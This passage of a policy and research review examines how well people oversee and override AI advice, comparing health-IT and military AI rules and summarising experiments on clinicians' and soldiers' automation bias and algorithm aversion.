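California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed all four. His office had been asking hospitals about their decision software since 2022. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how the vendors had built them. Bonta argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. In his letter, he also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.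 He noted that federal law requires hospitals to look for decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, which is harder without the card.

Hospitals and doctors objected too. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. The American College of Physicians warned that, without safeguards, the proposal could shift liability to physicians, though it didn't tie this warning to model cards in particular (ACP, 2026).

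ONC went ahead anyway, releasing the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The Federal Register published it on 28 October. The rule removes 14 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had planned to remove. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. These removals take effect on 28 December 2026, so the old requirements formally remain in place until then. The National Law Review reports that ONC again relied on developers' accounts of clinical users who did not engage.

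The two sides were partly talking about different readers. ONC is probably right that a doctor at two in the morning won't open a card with 31 entries. But a hospital committee could read the card once, learn that nobody had tested the program on surgical patients, and change how alerts for those patients appear. Bonta's evidence is mostly about readers like this committee. It shows that hospitals want the information, but not that they make better decisions with it. The missing research doesn't settle the matter either, since the requirement had applied for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove it.

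Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a large hospital system is better able to do so than a small rural one. Commenters complained that removing standard disclosures leaves healthcare providers to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

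HTI-5 keeps one requirement that directly concerns overrides. Certified systems must let users give feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which apply rules such as those in clinical guidelines, and must make that feedback exportable with a record of what the user did. A hospital could use these records to study how its doctors respond to drug-interaction warnings. The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools like the sepsis program, whose errors are harder to anticipate.

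### American military policy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the United States called the term flexible and said the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each target. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, nor does it always require one on the loop. It does require senior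 officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive covers weapon systems, so whether it applies to the targeting officer's program depends on what the program is connected to. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets and cues them to an operator, as long as the operator selects which to attack. If the program were part of a missile launcher's controls, the directive would apply. If it runs on a separate computer and sends nominations to planners, who then assign an aircraft, it looks more like intelligence software than part of a weapon, and the directive probably doesn't apply. If instead an armed drone attacked each nominated building unless the officer objected within ten minutes, the drone and the program together would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon,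 because they would select and engage targets without further human action.

This leaves a gap, because the separate program can influence the decision just as much. The officer's approval may be the only check on a week-old phone intercept, regardless of which computer displays it.

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and in the tactics for using it. The directive also calls for testing the weapon realistically against adversaries who adapt. These tests could include wrong target nominations to see whether operators reject them, but the directive doesn't specifically require that.

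### International texts on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, has a wider scope. It counts decision-support systems as military AI capabilities, so it covers the officer's program. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding.

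The declaration's training provision is the clearest in any of the military texts. It says states should train the personnel who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand the systems' capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training the people who approve its use matters because a commander who counts approved targets per shift can undo what the officer has learned. The declaration also calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. That would stop a malfunctioning program, but it may not stop one that ranks a building highly because of old phone data, since that program may be working as its designers intended.

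The UN talks are narrower still, because they cover only autonomous weapons. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In a report adopted by consensus in 2023, the group recommended that states limit the targets, duration and area of operations with autonomous weapons where appropriate, and give operators suitable training and instructions. It has since worked on a draft that could become the basis for an agreement. The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term many other states want. The group planned further sessions in 2026, before a review conference in November, so later wording may differ.

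The 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A program that only nominates buildings for an officer to approve falls outside that description. An agreement with a similar definition could therefore regulate autonomous weapons without covering programs whose rankings lead a person to fire.

### The requirements compared

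The table lists each text's requirements for the operator and for the system separately, because a program's good test results don't show that people can correct it.

| Text | Who must be able to override | What they must be told | What training is required | Must anyone measure whether overrides work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 13, 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | The deployer gets the system's purpose, accuracy and limits; overseers must be able to interpret its output | "Necessary" training, with no set content; general AI literacy measures already apply | No explicit duty |
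| **FDA guidance** of January 29, 2026 (not binding) | Nobody has a new right, but exempt software must leave the judgment to the professional | Inputs, method, validation results and gaps in the patient's data | None | No, though some developers may need usability tests |
| **HTI-1** (until December 28, 2026) | No provision | Source attributes of predictive tools | None for clinicians | No, but systems must collect feedback on evidence-based tools |
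| **HTI-5** (from December 28, 2026) | No provision | No source attributes | None for clinicians | No, but the feedback requirement stays |
| **Directive 3000.09** (2023 version, weapon systems only) | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment, which need not mean a veto over each target | The system's status, through an understandable interface | Certified training in capabilities and tactics | Realistic weapon tests, but no specific measure of overrides |
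| **Political Declaration** (2023, not binding) | No named operator; states should be able to deactivate a misbehaving system | Capabilities and limits, through training | Training for users and approvers, including on automation bias | No specific measure of overrides |
| **UN talks** (2023 report and May 2025 draft, autonomous weapons only) | No named operator; the draft calls for "context-appropriate" judgment and control | Suitable instructions | Suitable training for operators | No specific measure of overrides |

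## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Experiments can show whether people catch an AI system's mistakes. Researchers take cases with known answers, write errors into some of the advice, and randomly assign which version each participant sees. The decisions are scored by people who don't know which version the participant saw. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

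The planted errors are necessary because a study in which the AI is always right can't show how people respond when it is wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) studied emergency physicians looking for collapsed lungs, but used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. It acknowledges that its findings therefore provide no evidence about automation bias.

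*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately included wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 images looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

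### A trial with AI-trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of fictitious patients. They could consult ordinary reference works and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six vignettes. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which version. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the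 evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The gap was wider, at 18.3 points, for each physician's top-ranked diagnosis. According to the registry entry on MedPath, an answer earned full marks for the most accurate diagnosis and half marks for a reasonable alternative. ChatGPT use was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

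Only three of the six vignettes contained errors. If the whole gap arose in those three, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. Some of that difference may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled. No group worked without ChatGPT, so even a physician who spotted and ignored every error was compared with physicians who had the help of correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have prevented a much larger loss.

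ChatGPT-4o is now several generations old, but its age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. However, newer models may make such errors less often, and clinicians may trust them more. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning cue helps.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

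In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information has this effect, including a mistaken note from a colleague. On this view, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice and found nothing specific to AI.

To test whether the problem is specific to AI, researchers need a control group that receives the same wrong advice attributed to a human. If physicians do worse when the advice is attributed to AI, they are trusting AI too much. Equally poor performance in both groups would support the objection that wrong advice misleads physicians whatever its source.

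*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already made this comparison with chest X-rays. The 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight cases and received wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer in quality but were no better at resisting it. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

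This result favors the objection, although it may not fully apply to chatbots. Changing the label doesn't change the wording, and part of a chatbot's influence may come from its fluent, confident prose. A fuller test would use a chatbot's text and a colleague's text containing the same error, present each under both labels, and add a group that receives no advice.

Even if the objection is right and the mistake is an ordinary kind, it still harms the patient, so the hospital has a problem. But the hospital should then compare the AI's error rate with that of the colleague or reference work the doctor would otherwise consult. Timing also matters. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case, whereas software may offer its answer before they have formed a view.

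Doctors who agree with wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) checked for this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% when they couldn't see it.

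So most of the apparent deference was shared error. The remaining 17 points could be deference or chance (P = 0.09). Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the three authors works for the assistant's manufacturer. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, so the results reflect the help and mistakes of an old model.

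### When patients' results contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, the physicians had to spot an error from the case itself. In practice, they also see what happens to their patients, so they might recognize a faulty system if outcomes repeatedly contradicted its advice.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give a new drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

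In the first experiment, 70% of patients in every group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
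|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (105 physicians):** share treated | 89% | 56% | No reason to differ |
| Effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| **Experiment 2 (118 physicians):** share treated | 78% | 37% | No reason to differ |
| Effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians kept following the labels, and in the second experiment they also came to believe in a drug that did nothing.

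The feedback failed partly because the physicians' own choices had shaped it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others, because physicians gave an effective drug to more of the first group. To a physician keeping a rough tally, this gap looks like proof that the AI was right. To recognize the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

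The second experiment misled physicians in a different way. They would have seen about 16 "high sensitivity" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about eight "low sensitivity" patients, and it is natural to credit the drug for each recovery. Physicians could learn only from untreated patients that people recovered just as often without the drug, and a typical physician had left just six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave more doses to the "low sensitivity" group also rated the drug as more effective for that group. This correlation is consistent with physicians crediting the drug for the recoveries they saw, but doesn't prove that they did.

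No single outcome showed that the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, three in ten treated patients failed to recover whatever their label, so each failure looked like bad luck. The error is easier to recognize in the case of the man bleeding into his hip, because a drain full of blood points to one specific mistake.

The physicians' trust in the AI is partly defensible. The instructions gave no details about it, and many participants probably assumed that someone had validated it. If it had been tested on thousands of patients, 60 more would be a weak reason to overrule it. But that doesn't excuse their belief that the useless drug worked, since the instructions said its effectiveness was unproven. Vinas and her colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in a study that didn't attribute the classification to an AI, which again suggests a general weakness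 in learning from outcomes.

Clearer feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 vignettes each, with wrong advice in 11. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, although on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. Each vignette was a new problem, so the feedback taught participants that this AI was often wrong, but not how to tell which of its later recommendations were wrong.

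Their skepticism was still worth having. They judged 66% of the recommendations correctly, compared with the 48% they would have got by accepting everything. (Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which affects these figures slightly.)

### The cost of rejecting good advice

An AI that is wrong half the time makes skepticism look wise. With a more accurate system, the balance can tip the other way.

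In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues showed 100 photographs of eardrums to 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul. The clinicians diagnosed them first alone, then again three months later with an AI that was right about 95 of the 100. Their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 31.7% of the time.

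Those two percentages aren't quite a fair comparison of accepting and rejecting advice, because the clinicians chose which advice to reject and may have picked the harder images. The study's other counts imply that the AI was right in at least 64 of the 104 cases where clinicians rejected its answer. With the AI's help, the clinicians reached 90% accuracy, far above their unaided level but below the 95% they would have reached by always agreeing with it. The accuracy condition requires an operator overseeing a system that is 95% accurate to be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one.

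Junior residents were right in only eight of their 48 rejections. The three professors were right more often, in 11 of 26, but they rejected conflicting advice more often. Their score rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, but the senior residents overtook them, rising from 65.0% to 93.8%.

Two features of the study favor the AI. Yi and colleagues excluded every image on which their two reference experts disagreed, though a clinician's doubts might be most useful on such ambiguous images. All the clinicians also worked unaided first, so anything they learned in the next three months counts as a benefit of the AI.

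Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found more resistance to good advice. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether abnormal growth was present. In 16% of their decisions with AI support, they disregarded a correct AI prediction and got the diagnosis wrong. In interviews afterward, they often could say only that the advice "did not feel right".

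When their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the four experts among them switched in 16 of 57 cases (28%), and the 18 non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). The experts were no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, both groups gave up the correct answer nearly three times in ten. Experience did offer some protection in the mammogram study, and four experts are too few to settle whether it helps.

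A third study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), allows the same comparison. In it, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. The model, Llama 4 Scout, is old, and the researchers did not plant its errors. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how often clinicians in each study made each kind of mistake, as a share of the cases in which they could have made it. The ranges for the ear study follow from its published counts.

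| Study | Was right, then switched to the AI's wrong answer | Was wrong, and didn't take the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin questions | 17 of 48 (35%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's videos | 20 of 70 (29%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Yi and colleagues, eardrum images | 13 of 41–46 (about 30%) | 64–69 of about 445 (about 15%) |

In all three studies, clinicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about a third of the time, but their willingness to accept correction varied widely. In each study, rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers than following bad advice, largely because these AI systems were seldom wrong when the clinician was right. These counts don't account for how harmful each mistake was.

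### Revising and adapting advice

Some clinicians are more willing than the endoscopists to change their answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% for those who saw the woman. Much of the improvement came from a question about where to send the patient, for which only 12% had initially chosen the correct answer, the emergency department.

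This shows that physicians will revise a decision they have already made, but not that they can tell when they should. Goh and colleagues planted no errors, used a single case, and had no group that took a second look without AI. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written summary describing a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing that some physicians had missed.

The model dates from 2023. When Goh and colleagues repeated the same prompts in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer most physicians had initially chosen. Physicians who consulted that version might have received advice that supported their mistake.

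The operators described so far either accepted or rejected advice, but treatment decisions often allow clinicians to follow it in part. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They used complicated cases, where their AI was naturally weak, rather than planting errors. A panel of five experts judged which treatments were best.

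Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who always followed the recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Seeing the recommendation made physicians more likely to adopt it exactly, whether it was good or bad. But when it was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, with slightly more or less fluid or medication, and these plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

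A study that counted only acceptances would record those adjusted plans as rejections and miss their value. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), an earlier position paper with the same lead author, argues more broadly that measures such as reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. But adjustment isn't always possible, since the doctor can't treat half a bleed and the officer can't approve part of a strike on an occupied building.

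### From vignettes to the ward

The least realistic feature of many of these experiments is how often the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues put errors in the AI advice for half of one group's vignettes. If each error lowers a clinician's score on that case by about 28 points and a deployed system is wrong in 5% of cases, the average loss is only 1.4 points. This assumes that people catch rare errors as well as common ones, which is doubtful given Bainbridge's argument about vigilance.

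Vignettes also tend to leave out outside information, such as what the nurse knows about the drain in the hip case. Vinas and colleagues gave their physicians only a label and an outcome, and Yi and colleagues gave theirs a still photograph. Clinicians might well override more successfully with a patient in front of them.

Clinicians might follow wrong advice more or less often when treating real patients than they do in experiments. A wrong answer to a vignette harms no patient, so some participants may answer carelessly. The clinicians in the ear study had a minute for each reading but spent a median of three seconds. A doctor who could harm a patient would presumably take more care, but she might also follow the software because that is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

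The experiments also leave out colleagues. On a ward, a pharmacist may question an antibiotic order, or a consultant may discourage a junior doctor from departing from the protocol. Participants in an online study generally choose when to take part, whereas a doctor covering a surgical ward at two in the morning may be near the end of a long shift, with other patients waiting.

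## Experiments with soldiers and officers who receive AI advice

Experiments on AI advice in military decisions are still rare, and the largest one recruited members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They argued that civilians could stand in for soldiers because the task requires no military background and fairly junior personnel would do it.

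Participants first practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The team member was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn assigned these labels at random. They also chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong under every label.

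### Experience with AI and willingness to switch

Each participant received a score for AI background, based on how much they had heard about AI, whether they had used it or written code, and two quiz questions. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middle scores, and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

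The curve doesn't establish that, because it shows only how often people switched and counts a switch from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong. By switching rate alone, the most experienced people (16%) look more averse to AI than the novices (20%). The far end of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index.

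A result in the appendix is better evidence. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and counted how many of their changes after AI advice were improvements. About 50% were for people with little AI background, and nearly 70% were for those with the most. Someone who guessed at every aircraft and then switched at random would also score 50%, so the novices seem to have gained nothing from the advice, while the experienced participants could partly tell good advice from bad. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign AI experience at random, and people who write code may differ from others in many ways that help them spot aircraft.

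### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. They counted how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but those totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When they modelled only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These second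 rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often an operator will follow wrong advice.

Even the second pair understates the effect of wrong advice, because sometimes the AI gave the same wrong answer that the participant had already chosen. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicted participants only if their first answer was right. Cadets were right in 77% of their practice rounds and civilians in 52%. If their first answers in the later rounds were equally accurate, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, the civilian figure is close to the rate at which clinicians gave up correct diagnoses in the skin, gullet and ear studies.

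Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion. I would not rely much on these figures.

If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, their 229 rejections would mean they turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The most likely explanation is that the count includes everyone who kept their answer, even those whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

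The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had finished testing and in 4.6% when it hadn't, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%). Neither label had much effect on the civilians. Considering how well a system has been tested is sensible, and reliability disclosure is meant to encourage it, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because the "tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest.

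It is hard to say why the cadets did better. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and public experience with AI grew a great deal in between. The cadets were volunteers, more often men, more likely to have studied science or engineering, and better at the task before receiving any advice. Their military education may have helped, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Knowledge of AI is not an obvious explanation either. AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice, although the analysis tested only for a linear relationship and could have missed a nonlinear one.

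### Shoot or hold fire

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that put 81 trainee officers in a more lifelike position and found no effect of AI. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed through the sight of a remote weapon, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The stranger might be holding a rifle or gun, or only a camera or phone. The trainees could click to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

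Some clips had boxes and captions that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of the captions were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect captions detectably changed the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees gave the software little weight because they were confident in what they could see.

With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The software also only named objects and never advised anyone to fire, so a trainee who ignored a caption was not overriding a recommendation the way the targeting officer would by declining a nomination.

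### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which they report in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use for targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to have personnel assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

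*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a post that reprints the study's abstract, describes this information as three points of source data for each strike. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of these effects.

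Personnel approved more targets from human intelligence officers than from the program, which the three researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. But personnel were right to do so if the officers are more reliable than the program.

An approval rate, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether people approved the right strikes. Approvals were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the enemy, according to the same comment on Schneier's site, but these traits have no bearing on whether a building is a command post.

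Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but comparing two labels can only show which source people favour. Personnel who approved nearly everything from both sources would show no preference, yet could still be relying on the program far too much. The physicians who read chest X-rays for Gaube and her colleagues came close to this, since wrong advice misled them about equally under either label.

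The result for source data has a similar limit. Source data are a form of basis disclosure, and according to the abstract they led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But the gap could have closed because personnel approved more of the AI's strikes, fewer of the human officers' strikes, or some of each. To learn whether the data improved decisions, researchers would have to plant errors that the data could expose, such as a recommendation based on a phone intercept dated the previous week. The choice of data also matters, because three accurate facts about the building wouldn't help the targeting officer catch that error if the intercept's date were not among them.

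Strikes could increase even if officers are more reluctant to approve those nominated by AI. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the greater danger is the number of targets AI can produce. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could find 50 in a day. If officers approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process and only 45% of those from the AI system, strikes would rise from 90 a year to more than 8,000.

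### What senior American officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them directly about their trust in AI. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random so the researcher can work out how much each feature matters. The officers imagined the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

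| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

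The officers' average trust was above the midpoint, at 0.59, even for fully autonomous AI systems, but fell below it, to 0.47, when civilian deaths were highest. They trusted systems in which a person and the machine shared control more than manually operated ones. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology.

This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the descriptions told officers what had happened when the technology was used. It is reasonable to distrust a system after learning that it killed large numbers of civilians. But an officer reviewing a nomination has to decide before she knows who is in the building.

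Stated trust also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. One of Lushenko's officers wanted a strike system to be more than 95% accurate if nobody could be held accountable for it. That is a clear standard for buying a system, but the officer couldn't use it to decide which nominations to reject.

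### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force compared plans in a 2025 series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built tools that propose courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

In the second trial, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says that the software was about as accurate as the human teams, and that one change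 to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The third trial produced a much larger difference. Henley reports in an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the AI plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes. Seven teams had built AI tools, and the 97% is for the best of them, while the 48% is for human performance in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario. Both facts favour the machines, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points.

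These figures don't measure whether the operators could catch the bad plans. People who produce a workable plan only half the time may still be good at spotting flaws in someone else's. By the accuracy condition, an operator reviewing a tool that is right 70% of the time needs to be only about 2.3 times as likely to correct a bad plan as to reject a good one, but about 32 times as likely if the tool is right 97% of the time. The same operator's veto could therefore improve the first tool's plans and make the second tool's worse.

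The number of plans is another obstacle. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could check 100 plans a minute, so a person or a program has to shortlist some for review. Someone who sees only the shortlist can't correct a mistake in how the plans were chosen.

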